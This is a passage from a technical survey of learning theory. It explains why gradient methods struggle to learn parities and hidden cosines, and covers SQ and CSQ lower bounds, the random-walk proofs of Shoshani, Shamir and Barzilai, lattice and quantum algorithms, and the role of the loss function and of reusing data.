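where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying a parity by xᵢ gives another parity, over a set with one element more or fewer. Each derivative is therefore a multiple of the correlation between a parity and the indicator of a halfspace, which is called a Fourier coefficient of the halfspace.

These coefficients can be fairly large. If all entries of w are equal and d = |S| = 99, the coefficient for the full parity is about 0.04 in size. Shoshani and Shamir's Theorem 3 shows that such weights are very unusual. For a standard Gaussian w and no offset,

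E_w[(E_x[p_S(x)·1{w·x > 0}])²] < 6·exp(−|S|/4).

For |S| = 99, this means that a typical coefficient is at most about 10⁻⁵.

To prove it, they write the square as an average over two independent inputs x and y, then average over w first. The probability that a random w has a positive inner product with both x and y depends only on the angle between them, so it is a function of x·y/d, which they expand in powers. Each term in the j-th power involves at most j coordinates, so its product with p_S(x)p_S(y) averages to zero whenever j < |S|. Only the powers with j ≥ |S| remain, and their total contribution is exponentially small.

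This shows that the gradient is tiny at almost all weights, but training might still drift towards the few weights where it is larger. To rule this out, Shoshani and Shamir compare training with a second process, which replaces every gradient shorter than exp(−|S|/18) by zero. Because training is noisy, this change has little effect, and the two processes have almost the same distribution. The second process is a pure random walk until it reaches weights with a larger gradient. At every step of such a walk, the weights are Gaussian around zero, so the chance that they have a larger gradient is at most exp(−|S|/18). The result of training is therefore almost indistinguishable from a random network, which has almost no correlation with the parity.

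Flatness around the full parity also occurs in a very different model. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* considers tensor networks, which combine small arrays of numbers in a tree, and shows that the loss for learning the parity of all n bits has no bad local minima of minimum norm. From one half-learned state, the loss can decrease, but every path along which it does has order at least n/2, so the loss hardly falls at first.

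### Why the loss function matters here

Shoshani and Shamir's proof requires the distribution of the weights to stay the same in every direction during training. The correlation loss allows this because it contains only the tiny correlation with the parity. The square loss also contains E[f²], which makes the neurons interact and can push the weights in particular directions even when the gradient contains no information about the target.

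For a single ReLU neuron without an offset, E[f²] is ‖w‖²/2. A gradient step on this term shrinks w towards zero without changing its direction, so the random-walk argument still works. Shoshani and Shamir use this to prove a version for the square loss that also allows an offset. A single neuron cannot compute a parity, but if |S| is even and at least 4, some neuron, possibly with a minus sign in front, has a loss of at most 1 − 1/(8|S|²). Always predicting zero gives a loss of 1, so for |S| = d = 1,000 the best neuron improves on this by at least 10⁻⁷. With σ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, however, a million steps of noisy gradient descent improve the loss by less than 10⁻¹⁸, except with negligible probability.

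The case closest to practice, a network with a hidden layer trained on the square loss, is still open. So is ordinary SGD, whose noise depends on the current weights and varies with direction. Shoshani and Shamir conjecture that learning parities is hard for an extremely broad class of architectures, though not for the contrived ones on which SGD succeeds.

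## Does a nearly uninformative gradient make real training fail?

Theorem 7 bounds the information in the population gradient at one fixed setting of the weights. Training takes many steps, each depending on the earlier ones, so a learner might still gather enough information about w*. Shamir's Theorem 10 rules this out for methods that use only approximate gradients, if the errors in those gradients are as unhelpful as possible. SGD's gradient errors come from random sampling and need not be that unhelpful.

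### From one gradient to a whole run

An approximate gradient oracle with error ε takes a weight vector v and returns some fixed vector within distance ε of ∇F(v). A method that uses the oracle picks a starting point, possibly at random, and can use any rule to compute each new point from the answers so far. Plain gradient descent and Adam fit this description.

Let V be the bound on the gradient's variance from Theorem 7, with G chosen large enough to cover every v, and let ε be the cube root of V. Theorem 10 gives an oracle with error ε for each w*. Suppose a method takes at most p/ε steps using these oracles, for any p between 0 and 1. Then, except with probability p over the random choice of w*, the distribution of the method's output does not depend on w*.

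The proof constructs an oracle that compares the true gradient at each v with the average gradient over all directions of w*. If the two are within ε of each other, the oracle returns the average. Otherwise it returns the true gradient. Either way, the error is at most ε.

If the oracle always returned the average gradient, a deterministic method would visit the same points v₁, v₂, … for every w*. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true gradient at any one of these points is more than ε from the average with probability at most V/ε² = ε. The probability that this happens at least once in T steps is at most Tε, which is at most p if T ≤ p/ε. If it never happens, the real run is identical to the hypothetical one, so its output does not depend on w*. For a randomized method, the same argument works for each outcome of its random choices.

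In the earlier example with d = 1,000, V was about 8·10⁻²¹·G. With G = 1, ε is about 2·10⁻⁷, so at p = 0.01 the theorem covers about 50,000 steps. Shamir's own proof has 10 instead of 40 as the constant, which gives an ε of 1.2·10⁻⁷ and about 80,000 steps. Both errors are close to the single-precision rounding error for a number near 1.

The guarantee is much weaker for large networks. With a million weights and G about a million, ε rises to 2·10⁻⁵, and the theorem covers only about 500 steps. Doubling d to 2,000 raises the number of steps covered to about nine billion.

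The proof uses the cube root only for convenience. It works for any error τ and then covers pτ²/V steps. Averaging a million examples leaves an error of roughly 0.001, and with that error the proof covers more than 10¹² steps in the example with G = 1. The errors in real training are therefore easily large enough to hide the signal.

But the oracle in the proof removes the part of the gradient that depends on w*, and sampling errors don't do that. Theorem 10 therefore shows that the accuracy of the gradients alone cannot guarantee success, but it leaves open whether some methods with errors of this size succeed.

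### Random noise and the batch size

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* replaces the adversary with random noise. The targets have labels ±1, and each training step uses the average gradient over m fresh examples plus noise of size σ. The probability of a wrong prediction after training is then at least

½ − (J/σ)·(1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently from the class. For random parities on d bits, C = 2⁻ᵈ. J is the "junk flow", the sum of the step size times the gradient's length over a training run on labels chosen by coin flips. It doesn't depend on the target class.

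Suppose J/σ = 100 and d = 100. With exact averages, 1/m is zero and the bound is within 3·10⁻⁶ of ½. With batches of 10¹² examples, the bound still guarantees an error of at least 0.4. With a single example per step, the bound is negative, so it is useless. No proof could give a useful bound for single examples at this level of generality, because SGD with one example per step can learn parities on a suitable network.

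### Early experiments on parities

Experiments in 2017 and 2018 suggested that ordinary training fails on parities. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, the target was a parity over a random subset of d bits. The network had one hidden layer of 10d ReLU neurons, several times as many as it needs to compute any parity. Training minimized the hinge loss, which penalizes predictions that have the wrong sign or are too close to zero. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as d grew, and around d = 30 the network did no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

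There are about a billion parities on 30 bits. The paper bounds the gradient's variance across them by G/2³⁰, and this bound also holds for the hinge loss. The gradient for any one parity therefore typically differs from the average by at most √G/33,000, and a learner would have to average about a billion examples to detect that difference. This agrees with the experiment but does not prove that flatness caused the failure.

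A second experiment in the same paper encoded a parity in images. Each input consisted of k small black-and-white pictures, each showing a line that sloped up or down, and the label was the product of the k slopes, written as +1 or −1. One convolutional network scored each picture, and another network combined the scores. Trained only on the final label, the system learned more slowly as k grew, and when k was large enough, it made no progress in 20,000 steps. The same system did far better in 2,500 steps when training also used the slope of each picture, so the network could represent the solution and the problem was the training signal.

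Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons on pictures of a 13 × 13 grid. Each square was black with probability ½, and the label was the parity of the number of black squares. After up to 80 passes over 1,000 training pictures, the network fitted the training set but did no better than chance on new pictures. Gaussian elimination can solve this task with only a few more than 169 examples, so the training set contained enough information to learn the parity function.

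This is a different kind of failure because, with only 1,000 fixed pictures, the average gradient over the training set is far from the population gradient and contains plenty of information about those pictures. The network could therefore memorize their labels without learning the rule.

Even some practical networks are exceptions. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* mentions that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits one at a time, can learn the parity of all d bits. In this case the subset is known in advance, so the designer can choose an architecture that suits it.

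### Why single examples can be enough

In the same 2018 paper, Abbe and Sandon warned that inspecting the gradient is usually not enough to prove that SGD fails. Their follow-up, *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, gives the full counterexample. If some algorithm learns a family of yes-or-no functions on bit strings from examples in polynomial time, then SGD also learns that family, to almost the same accuracy, in polynomially many steps on a polynomial-size network. The starting weights are designed instead of random, but they do not depend on the target. The construction also tolerates some noise in the gradients, at levels where no SQ algorithm can learn parities.

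The construction works because each SGD step adds a multiple of the current input x to the first-layer weight vectors. In an ordinary network, SGD adds successive examples together in the same weights. The designed network stores data in some weights and uses others to compute with it, so that SGD simulates another algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the gradients of some neurons in this network become zero at some stage, which keeps the stored data from changing.

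Small batches can reveal individual examples too. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) studies a learner that receives averages over b fresh examples, each average accurate to within τ. Suppose the learner queries the fraction of a batch of 1,000 examples that have a certain property. The true fraction is a multiple of 0.001, so if τ is below 0.0005, the learner can round to the nearest multiple and recover the exact count.

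The fraction in the batch typically differs from the true probability by about 0.016. An SQ lower bound treats this difference as meaningless error, but it depends on which examples are in the batch, so a learner that knows the batch average precisely enough can use it to reconstruct complete examples. The paper proves that if τ < 1/(2b), such a learner can use about 10mn/δ queries to simulate any algorithm that uses m examples of n bits, with failure probability δ. For m = 110, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 11 million queries.

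SQ bounds can be too pessimistic about SGD on simple problems too, not just on contrived networks. In an example from Barzilai and Shamir, the inputs are random vectors of d signs and the target is one of the coordinates, h(x) = xᵢ. They allow queries whose answers are vectors, as gradients are, and show that an adversarial oracle with error τ can force the learner to make at least τ²d/2 queries. With d = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.1, that is 5,000 queries, each of which would take on the order of 100 examples to answer.

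A learner that looks at the examples needs only about 30. The correct coordinate agrees with the label every time, while each wrong one agrees 30 times in a row with probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. SGD on a simple, sparsely connected network also needs a number of examples that grows only as log d. The SQ bound is much worse because the signal is a vector of length 1/√d, and an adversary can hide it with an error of the same length. Sampling errors are just as long, but they spread over all the coordinates, so they barely affect the correct one.

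### SGD as a random walk

None of these examples shows that SGD can learn a rapidly oscillating target with an ordinary network. Barzilai and Shamir proved that it cannot in one fairly standard setting, and their proof does not add any noise to the gradients.

Their inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is sin(u·x), where u can be any fixed vector of length √d. The predictor is

f(x) = σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(wₘ·x),

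with m neurons and an activation function σ such as the ReLU. The starting weights are independent Gaussians with variance 1/d. Each step uses the gradient of the correlation loss on one fresh example, with a step size of at most 1/d.

For large enough d, the loss stays within S·exp(−Cd) of its starting value throughout the first exp(d^(1/3)) steps, with probability at least 1 − 2m·exp(−d^(1/3)). Here S is the sum of the neurons' root-mean-square outputs at the start plus the same sum at the current step, and C > 0 depends only on the activation function.

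The number of steps grows faster than any polynomial in d. It is about 22,000 for d = 1,000, two billion for d = 10,000 and 10⁴³ for d = 1,000,000. The theorem gives no minimum d above which it applies, so these figures only illustrate the growth.

To see why training makes no progress, consider a single neuron with weight vector w. Each step changes w by −ηaₜxₜ, where xₜ is the current example and aₜ is the derivative of the loss with respect to w·xₜ. After T steps,

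w_T = w₀ − η(a₁x₁ + … + a_T x_T).

If the numbers aₜ were constants, this would be a sum of independent Gaussian vectors, and w would perform a random walk with no preferred direction. The cosine ρ of the angle between w and u would then typically be about 1/√d in size.

At such small alignments the population gradient is negligible. To see this, split u into a part parallel to w and a perpendicular part u⊥. The neuron's output depends only on w·x, which is independent of u⊥·x. Averaging over u⊥·x therefore multiplies the correlation between the neuron and the target by

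E[cos(u⊥·x)] = exp(−‖u⊥‖²/2) = exp(−d(1 − ρ²)/2).

With d = 1,000 and ρ = 0.1, this factor is about 10⁻²¹⁵, and even at ρ = 0.9 it is only about 5·10⁻⁴². The gradient on a single example has a length of order √d. SGD could not detect the target until the neuron pointed almost exactly along u, and without a signal, only the random walk could turn the neuron in that direction.

The difficulty in the proof is that each aₜ depends on the current example and, through the weights, on all earlier ones. Barzilai and Shamir compare two rates of growth. The squared length of w grows by about η²d·E[aₜ²] per step, because a Gaussian input has squared length about d. The squared component of w along u grows by at most about η² times the largest possible aₜ² per step. The squared alignment therefore stays near κ/d, up to logarithmic factors, where κ is the ratio of the largest aₜ² to its average.

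κ is called the gradient condition number. For a ReLU neuron, aₜ is −sin(u·xₜ) when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Its square is at most 1 and averages about ¼ when the alignment is small, so κ is about 4. If κ were very large, a few rare examples could dominate the sum, and the comparison with a random walk would no longer hold.

A long enough random walk would eventually find u by chance. At any given time, the probability of an alignment of ρ or more is roughly exp(−dρ²/2). Over exp(d^(1/3)) steps, the largest alignment is therefore of order d^(−1/3), which is still small. The proof works with any exponent below ½ in place of 1/3.

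### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem relies on the correlation loss. Under this loss, unlike the square loss, the neurons do not interact, so Barzilai and Shamir can analyse each one separately and add up the failure probabilities. The theorem therefore also covers networks much wider than d, as long as their width is polynomial in d.

The limit on the step size still allows the weights to change completely during the run. With η = 1/d and ReLU neurons, the accumulated updates are as long as the starting weight vector after about 4d steps. However, the weights move in directions that have nothing to do with u.

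The activation function must have a bounded derivative, and the mean square of that derivative over Gaussian inputs of any variance must not be much smaller than the square of the bound. The ReLU, leaky ReLU, GELU, softplus and sine functions all meet these conditions. Training fails even with sine activations, which give every neuron the same form as the target. The network in the theorem has no offsets or trained output weights.

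Barzilai and Shamir's framework also gives polynomial lower bounds for targets that do not oscillate quickly. Their general theorem covers deep networks too, but one has to assume that κ stays moderate, and d must be much larger than the square of the first layer's width. For the networks designed to learn parities, κ becomes infinite, so the theorem does not apply to them or contradict their success. Nobody knows whether only contrived networks have a large κ.

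The theorem settles one case of a broader conjecture in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. The conjecture concerns the squared correlation between a target and a network with random Gaussian weights, averaged over those weights. It predicts that if this average falls faster than any inverse polynomial in d, training for polynomially many steps from such weights fails, with or without added noise. The 2018 version of the paper stated this as a claim, without a proof.

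A nearly uninformative gradient can make real SGD fail for ordinary two-layer networks. But the proof has to use facts about the network and its starting weights, whereas Theorem 10 allows any differentiable predictor.

### Recovering w* by lattice reduction

The lattice algorithm of Song, Zadik and Bruna avoids gradients altogether and works directly with the labels, which must be extremely precise.

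The label y = cos(2πw*·x) determines z = arccos(y)/(2π), which lies between 0 and ½. Since the cosine is even and periodic,

w*·x = sz + k,

where s is an unknown sign and k an unknown whole number. If the learner knew s and k for d of the examples, it could find w* by solving d linear equations.

To find them, the algorithm uses one more example than there are dimensions. Any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the learner can compute numbers λᵢ, not all zero, with Σλᵢxᵢ = 0. Taking the inner product with w* gives

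Σ sᵢ(λᵢzᵢ) + Σ kᵢλᵢ = 0.

The learner knows all the λᵢ and λᵢzᵢ, and the unknowns sᵢ and kᵢ are integers. So it has to find fairly small integer coefficients that make a combination of 2d + 2 known numbers add up to zero.

For example, let d = 1 and w* = 2.3, with inputs 1 and √2. Then w*·x is 2.3 for the first input and about 3.2527 for the second, but the labels only reveal z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ ≈ 0.2527. Since √2·1 − 1·√2 = 0, one can take λ₁ = √2 and λ₂ = −1. The integers 1, 2, 1 and 3 satisfy

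1·(√2z₁) + 2·√2 − 1·z₂ − 3·1 = 0,

so w*·1 = z₁ + 2 = 2.3.

The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm can find such integer relations in polynomial time by looking for short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. If the numbers have only a few digits, many wrong combinations also come close to zero. Song, Zadik and Bruna prove that once the numbers have on the order of d³ digits, ignoring logarithmic factors, the only short relations left are multiples of the correct one. The algorithm therefore works only with label errors up to about exp(−d³).

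For d = 100, this means labels with about a million digits, while standard double precision gives 16. The running time also grows quickly with d. They cite a bound of order d⁶·log³M for the lattice step, where M is the length of the longest vector in the input. With d³ digits, the bound is about d¹⁵. The algorithm matters as a proof of what is possible, but it is not a practical way to learn cosines.

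The lattice algorithm plays the same role here as Gaussian elimination does for parities. Both methods turn individual examples into exact equations, and both break down when the labels are noisy. In principle, SGD might be able to carry out the lattice algorithm too, on a network designed for it and with inputs written in binary, because the universality theorem covers every efficient learner on bit strings.

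### What changes when the labels are noisy

The hardness result of Song, Zadik and Bruna for larger label errors does not come from a lack of data. If the errors are below a small constant β, an exponential-time algorithm approximately finds w* from about d·log(‖w*‖/β) examples. It tries a fine grid of directions and keeps the one consistent with the most labels.

The hardness proof starts from a problem called continuous learning with errors. A distinguisher receives Gaussian vectors x, each paired with a number z between −½ and ½. It must decide whether z is w*·x plus a little Gaussian noise, reduced modulo 1, or is uniformly random and independent of x.

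Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn ψ(w*·x) from slightly noisy labels, where ψ has period 1 and limited slope. The distinguisher could then replace every z with ψ(z) and run the algorithm on the result. In the first case, ψ(z) is the correct label up to a small error, because adding an integer to z doesn't change ψ(z) and the limited slope keeps the effect of the noise small. The learned predictor therefore does better than a constant. In the second case, the labels are independent of the inputs, so no predictor can do better than a constant. The distinguisher can tell the two cases apart by measuring the predictor's loss on new examples.

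Earlier work had shown that, for ‖w*‖ ≥ 2√d and noise of at least 1 over some polynomial in d, solving this problem would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector in any lattice to within a factor polynomial in d. The hardness result assumes that no such quantum algorithm exists. Nobody had shown the lattice problem to be NP-hard at this factor, but as of 2021, the best polynomial-time algorithms could not even reach factors of 2^(d^c) for any constant c < 1.

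This hardness result covers SGD on any network, including the contrived ones, as well as algorithms that never compute a gradient. It therefore answers part of the objection to Theorem 10, but only for noisy labels and only if the lattice conjecture is true. The result is asymptotic, so it does not strictly apply to any single d. For d = 100, however, a label error of d⁻⁸ is 10⁻¹⁶, about the rounding error in double precision. That seems much closer to the hard case than to the errors of exp(−d³) that the lattice algorithm requires.

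Song, Zadik and Bruna conjecture that learning is still hard in the gap between the two cases, with errors of exp(−d^c) for c < 1.

### Quantum examples

*Quantum advantage for learning shallow neural networks with natural data distributions* (Lewis, Gilboa and McClean, 2025) gives an efficient quantum algorithm for periodic targets. The algorithm uses a different kind of data, a quantum example state, which is a superposition of all the inputs, each paired with its label and weighted by the input distribution. Measuring the state gives one ordinary labelled example and destroys the superposition.

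A quantum computer can apply a Fourier transform to the whole superposition. The algorithm can then use the concentration of the target's spectrum near multiples of w*, which makes gradient methods fail, to help find w*. After that, gradient descent only has to fit the shape of the wave.

When the inputs are uniform and the target is made up of K cosines with unknown weights, the algorithm needs on the order of dK queries, up to logarithmic factors that include the length of w*. Each query returns the average of a measurement on the state, and an error of 1 over a polynomial is acceptable. The result extends to Gaussian, generalized Gaussian and logistic inputs if the distributions are wide enough to be nearly flat over the relevant range. It also places some restrictions on w*, such as requiring all its entries to be positive.

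Lewis and colleagues adapt Theorem 10 to these restrictions and conclude that classical gradient methods need exponentially many steps. For wide Gaussian distributions, they prove the same for all CSQ algorithms, which use only approximate correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. Their algorithm's exponential advantage is over these classes of methods, not every classical algorithm. The lattice-based hardness result does not directly cover the parameters for which their algorithm works, though they expect learning to be hard there too.

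The quantum algorithm is consistent with the belief that noisy cosines are hard even for quantum computers. That belief concerns quantum computers that receive ordinary examples, each an input and its label, and these examples cannot simply be turned into the superposition the algorithm needs.

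## How much depends on the square loss and on periodic targets?

Shamir's theorems on natural inputs concern the square loss and periodic targets. Since 2020, researchers have found networks that don't oscillate but are also hard for gradient descent to learn with the square loss. Much of that hardness disappears when the loss changes or when training uses the same examples twice, but periodic targets remain hard under either change, at least for smooth losses.

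### Correlational and general queries

The gradient of the square loss depends on the labels only through E[y∇f]. Each coordinate of this vector has the form E[y·q(x)], where q does not depend on the label. Such an expectation is a correlational statistical query (CSQ), the only kind of query a CSQ algorithm uses. A general SQ algorithm can also use expectations such as E[y²·q(x)] or E[sign(y)·q(x)]. Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, note that the logistic loss has the same limitation as the square loss. For a prediction f, the logistic loss can be written as log(1 + eᶠ) − yf, so its gradient is also linear in y.

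With ±1 labels the distinction hardly matters, because y² is always 1. With real-valued labels it can matter a great deal. Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is the product of three hidden coordinates, y = x₁x₂x₃. A learner that computes E[y·(xⱼ² − 1)] gets zero for every j, because flipping the sign of x₁ flips y and leaves xⱼ² unchanged. If it squares the label first, it gets

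E[y²·(xⱼ² − 1)] = E[xⱼ⁴] − E[xⱼ²] = 3 − 1 = 2

when j is 1, 2 or 3, and zero for every other coordinate. So d queries reveal the target.

A better choice of q would not help the CSQ learner much. Products over different sets of coordinates are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, so, by the counting argument for parities, a query with tolerance τ rules out at most 1/τ² products. There are about 1.7·10¹³ products of 10 coordinates out of 100, so at a tolerance of 0.001 a CSQ learner needs about 17 million queries to search them all.

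Goel and colleagues make the same point with Hermite polynomials, a larger family that includes these products. They cite an SQ algorithm that learns this family in time polynomial in the dimension and the logarithm of the degree. The existence of a large family of orthogonal real-valued targets therefore implies hardness only for CSQ algorithms.

### Networks that do not oscillate

Goel and colleagues constructed such a family from ordinary networks with one hidden layer. Choose a set S of k coordinates and let x_S be the list of their values. The network has one neuron for each of the 2ᵏ patterns w of k signs:

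f_S(x) = Σ_w χ(w)·[w·x_S/√k]₊,

where χ(w) is the product of the signs in w. All the weight vectors have length 1, the output weights are 1 or −1, and there are no offsets. For k = 2 and S = {1, 2}, the four neurons add up to

(|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|)/√2.

This is √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with the sign of x₁x₂. Doubling the input doubles the output, so along any ray from the origin the function rises or falls in a straight line. (With ReLU neurons k has to be even, because for odd k above 1 the sum is zero everywhere.)

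Flipping the sign of one coordinate in S flips the sign of f_S, and flipping a coordinate outside S has no effect. If S and T are different sets of size k, some coordinate belongs to only one of them. Flipping it changes the sign of f_S·f_T but leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so E[f_S·f_T] equals its own negative and is therefore zero. The argument works for any input distribution with this symmetry.

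With m = 2ᵏ neurons, there are C(d, k) mutually orthogonal networks. Goel and colleagues deduce that a CSQ algorithm needs d^(Ω(log m)) queries, even with a tolerance as small as d^(−Ω(log m)). If m grows polynomially with d, the number of queries grows faster than any polynomial in d. The bound covers gradient descent on the square loss for any predictor, however large. One weakness is that the targets may be small, since Goel and colleagues guarantee only that the root mean square of f_S is at least exp(−O(k)). The learner may therefore have to reach an error of 1/poly(d) to do better than predicting zero.

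They also trained a network of 1,280 neurons on 6,000 examples of a target with 14 inputs and 256 ReLU neurons. Its training error fell almost to zero, but its test error stayed high. There are only 3,003 possible sets S here, so the examples contained enough information to find the right one. But as in Abbe and Sandon's grid experiment, the network could memorize its fixed training set, so flat population gradients may not be the cause of the high test error.

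Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks*, independently found a stronger bound. They place the weight vectors of 2k ReLU neurons in a plane, spaced π/k apart, and alternate the signs of the output weights. For k = 2 this gives |x₁| − |x₂|, up to sign. For any k, rotating the plane by π/k flips the function's sign, so the function is uncorrelated with every polynomial of degree less than k.

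The target applies this function to the input's projection onto a hidden plane in d dimensions. Two random planes are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, and the correlation between their targets is at most about the k-th power of the cosine of the smallest angle between them. If this cosine is 0.02 and the network has 16 neurons, so that k = 8, the correlation is below 3·10⁻¹⁴. To get the error below some constant, a CSQ algorithm needs either 2^(d^Ω(1)) queries or a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)). The exponent now grows with the number of neurons instead of its logarithm, so the bound is superpolynomial whenever the number of neurons grows with d.

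The alternating signs are essential. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with positive output weights and up to roughly √(log d) neurons. It uses the matrix E[y(xxᵀ − I)], which is proportional to the sum of the matrices wᵢwᵢᵀ, each multiplied by its neuron's output weight. When the output weights are positive, the terms cannot cancel, so the algorithm can recover the span of the weight vectors from this matrix. In the planar construction, the alternating signs make the terms cancel completely for k > 2.

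Neither family is natural in Shamir's sense, because the weight vectors are far from linearly independent. One family has 2ᵏ weight vectors in a k-dimensional space, and the other has 2k in a plane.

### Squaring the labels

For both families, y² reveals what the correlations hide. For the ReLU networks f_S, the fact that doubling the input doubles the output leads to

E[y²·(xⱼ² − 1)] = 2E[y²]/k

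for every j in S, and zero for every other j. So d queries find S, which determines the whole target. For the planar networks, scaled so that E[y²] = 1, the matrix E[y²(xxᵀ − I)] is exactly the projection onto the hidden plane. Its two leading eigenvectors give the plane, and a two-dimensional problem remains.

These two lower bounds therefore come from the square loss. The gradients of some other losses contain the missing information. For example, the gradient of E[(f − y)⁴] contains the term 12E[y²f∇f]. Gradient descent on this loss might still fail to find the target, but the CSQ bounds no longer rule out success.

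The hardness returns if the labels are random bits. In a second theorem, Goel and colleagues apply a function such as tanh to the network's output to get c(x), then set the label to +1 with probability (1 + c(x))/2 and to −1 otherwise. Since y² is now always 1, squaring the label gives no information. They prove that every SQ algorithm needs d^(Ω(log m)) queries to do noticeably better than chance, so changing the loss does not help.

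### The information exponent

For targets of the form φ(u·x), where u is a unit vector, the information exponent k of φ measures more precisely how much the square loss hides. It uses the Hermite polynomials t, t² − 1, t³ − 3t, t⁴ − 6t² + 3 and so on, which are uncorrelated with each other when t is standard Gaussian. The exponent k is the degree of the first one that has a nonzero correlation with φ. It is 1 for φ(t) = t and 3 for φ(t) = t³ − 3t. For φ(t) = t²exp(−t²) it is 4, because the correlation with t² − 1 is exactly zero.

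Suppose a neuron σ(w·x) has a unit weight vector w, and let ρ = w·u be its alignment with the target. Then

E[σ(w·x)φ(u·x)] = c₀ + c₁ρ + c₂ρ² + …,

where cⱼ is the product of the j-th Hermite coefficients of σ and φ. The terms from c₁ to cₖ₋₁ vanish, so the pull towards u is of order ρᵏ⁻¹. At a random start ρ is about 1/√d, which makes the pull about d^(−(k−1)/2). The noise averages out only in proportion to 1/√T over T steps, so SGD needs about dᵏ⁻¹ steps to notice it.

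Barzilai and Shamir use their random-walk argument to prove this lower bound for ordinary SGD on the correlation loss. A two-layer network with Gaussian initialization needs about d^max(k−1, 1) steps, up to logarithmic factors, before its loss improves noticeably. Earlier work showed that about this many steps suffice for a version of SGD that keeps the weights on a sphere and takes very small steps. Barzilai and Shamir also treat targets with several hidden directions. If the target is a product of p smooth, bounded, mean-zero functions, each applied to its own perpendicular direction, the information exponent is p. SGD then needs about dᵖ⁻¹ steps for p ≥ 2, provided the gradient condition number stays moderate.

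The information exponent doesn't explain why periodic targets are hard, because it depends on whether a correlation is exactly zero and not on how small it is. The target sin(u·x) with ‖u‖ = √d has an information exponent of 1 because its correlation with the linear function in the direction of u is nonzero. That correlation is √d·exp(−d/2), which is about 2·10⁻²¹ for d = 100.

### Using an example twice

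For y = t³ − 3t, the correlation E[y·t] is zero but E[y³·t] is 324, so a learner that could cube its labels would find u easily. One-pass SGD on the square loss uses each example once and cannot do this. Training on the same examples more than once has an effect similar to cubing the labels.

To see how, consider a step on one example (x, y) from a point where the network's output is zero. The step changes a neuron's weight vector to

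w′ = w + c·y·σ′(w·x)·x,

where c depends on the step size and the output weight. If the same input comes back, the neuron receives

w′·x = w·x + c·y·σ′(w·x)·‖x‖².

When an example is reused, w′·x depends on its label y, so the next gradient, which contains y·σ′(w′·x), is a nonlinear function of y. For a fresh example, w′·x does not depend on the new label. If the step averages over a batch of order d examples, the term with ‖x‖² is comparable in size to all the other terms combined.

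Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two steps on the same batch of order d examples can give the weights an overlap with u that does not shrink as d grows. The proof requires a smooth activation function with suitable derivatives, and a polynomial F for which E[F(y)·(u·x)] is not zero. The result disproved a conjecture that reusing data could reduce the number of examples only to about d^max(k/2, 1).

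In simulations of a single ReLU neuron with 15,000 examples in dimension d = 5,000, gradient descent on a fixed batch aligned the neuron with the target t³ − 3t in two steps. Fresh batches of the same size produced no alignment. One-pass SGD with single examples would need about 25 million steps by the estimate dᵏ⁻¹, with k = 3 for this target.

Neither method aligned with t⁴ − 6t² + 3. This function is even, so every function of its label is also even in u·x and therefore uncorrelated with u·x. Dandi and colleagues show that no fixed number of steps is enough in such cases. Some nonlinear functions of y still correlate with (u·x)² − 1, which makes this limit less severe. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work showed SGD with reused batches learns polynomial φ from about d examples, up to logarithmic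 factors.

### Changing the loss

A different loss can reveal u without reusing data. With the absolute loss |f − y|, the gradient depends on the label through sign(f − y). If the network's output starts near zero, the gradient is about −E[sign(y)∇f]. For y = t³ − 3t, the correlation E[sign(y)·t] is about −0.44, so the first gradient has a component along u that does not shrink with d. Barzilai and Shamir cite several papers that find that small changes to the training procedure get around the CSQ bounds, including a 2024 paper by Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro.

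The generative exponent s measures how hard learning remains when the learner may transform the labels. It is the lowest degree, at least 1, of a Hermite polynomial in u·x that correlates with some function of the label. Any SQ algorithm needs a tolerance at least as fine as about d^max(s/2, 1) examples would provide. The table compares this number of examples with the number of steps that one-pass SGD needs at d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Barzilai and Shamir's theorem requires a bounded φ, so it covers only the last row. The SGD figures for the polynomials come from the earlier analysis of SGD on a sphere.

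| φ(t) | Information exponent | Steps for one-pass SGD | Generative exponent | Examples by the SQ bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 1 | 10³ | 1 | 10³ |
| t² − 1 | 2 | 10³ | 2 | 10³ |
| t³ − 3t | 3 | 10⁶ | 1 | 10³ |
| t⁴ − 6t² + 3 | 4 | 10⁹ | 2 | 10³ |
| t²exp(−t²) | 4 | 10⁹ | 4 | 10⁶ |

For polynomials, learning takes more than about d examples only because of the square loss and the single pass through the data. For t²exp(−t²), part of this difficulty remains under any loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues give a gradient-based method for training a two-layer network that matches the SQ bound for every s, up to logarithmic factors. The method combines a general choice of loss with deliberate perturbations of the weights, which takes it well beyond ordinary SGD. In their experiments on t²exp(−t²), the number of examples it needed grew roughly like d², in line with the bound.

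### Why periodic targets stay hard

Transforming the labels does not help with a hidden cosine. Since cos²θ = ½ + ½cos 2θ, squaring the label gives another cosine with a vector twice as long, which is even harder to detect. More generally, any function of ψ(w*·x) is also a periodic function of w*·x, and Shamir's argument applies to it if it is bounded and has bounded variation.

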